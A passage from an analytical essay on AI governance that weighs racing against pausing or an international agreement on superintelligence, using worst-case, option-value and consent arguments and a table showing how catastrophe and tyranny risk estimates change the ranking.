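Some people reject expected value for decisions this large and might instead choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Taken literally, this rule cannot rank the policies, because extinction is possible under all of them. A more useful version is to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible. The ranking then depends entirely on which outcome is worst. If it is extinction, the rule favours a strict halt, however much tyranny the halt might bring. If it is a cruel and permanent dictatorship, the rule favours whatever keeps power most widely spread, even at a higher risk of extinction.

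Economists have studied a narrower worst-case problem, in which a regulator does not know what a developer will learn about its own technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a fixed tax on research and development, up to a hard limit, gives the best guarantee. When the regulator is learning too, the limit should change with the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly concludes that an adaptive limit works well whatever the developer knows or wants. These results support pacing over an unlimited race or a permanent ban. However, they concern a regulator and a developer, and do not help much with rival states or with a regulator who might seize power.

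Preserving options also favours pacing. *Technology Speed Limits* points out that slowing down now keeps open the option of stopping later, whereas nobody can undo the release of a dangerous technology. Barnett and Scher likewise want governments to build an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and technical tools needed for a halt) before deciding whether to use it. But an off switch adds an option only if somebody would use it in time, and the people who control it could abuse it.

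An agreement can also remove options. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit clause can generally end only if every party consents. Someone who wants to preserve options should therefore prefer a treaty that expires unless governments renew it. They should also oppose a race to dominate the world, because it would leave only the winner with options.

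A third approach is to refuse to impose some risks on people without their consent. The mathematician Haggstrom argues for this against Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Since nobody has obtained this, his rule currently favours a halt.

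The same principle creates a problem for some halts. An agreement run by the United States and China would impose surveillance, delay and some risk of tyranny on billions of people who cannot vote in either country. Supporters could reply that failing to deliver a cure is less serious than risking someone's life, but that does not excuse the surveillance. A strict consent rule would therefore count against both racing and a halt imposed by two governments. Limits approved by many countries would satisfy it more easily. Finke thinks the public in the United States and Britain plausibly supports limits, but says data from most other countries is sparse.

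### The estimates that decide the ranking

To see which numbers matter most, suppose that an agreement has a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and an 8 per cent risk of tyranny, and that delay costs 1 point. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the agreement costs 13 points against racing's 15. Changing any one of these estimates far enough would make the policies equal:

| Estimate | Starting value | Value at which the policies are equal |
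|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk under racing | 10% | 8% |
| Catastrophe risk under the agreement | 4% | 6% |
| Tyranny risk under racing | 5% | 3% |
| Tyranny risk under the agreement | 8% | 10% |
| Badness of tyranny, relative to catastrophe | 1 | 1.67 |
| Cost of delay | 1 point | 3 points |

Reasonable people could disagree by much more than any of these changes. Moving one probability by 2 percentage points could reverse the ranking, and nobody can estimate any of the probabilities that precisely.

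How much an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe depends largely on what safety researchers achieve with the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how large this effect could be. In a scenario built from the AI Futures Project's judgements, full-speed development has a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A policy that starts with safety research and delays AI by at most a year reduces the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. Gan does not measure the risk and the lost services in the same units, but dividing the 13 per cent loss by the 67-point fall in risk suggests that the policy is worthwhile if avoiding catastrophe is worth more than about a fifth of those services, and almost everyone would agree that it is.

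That result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the risk under roughly 1 per cent a month without delaying AI by more than a year. Slowing down also means living longer with existing models, so a delay that produced little useful research could raise the total risk.

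There is even less evidence about the difference in tyranny risk. Forethought has not modelled how the added concentration of power compares with the risk of AI takeover, even for the narrower question of a single Western project. Comparing a race with an agreement is harder, because it requires judging how two rival governments would use powers that neither has yet.
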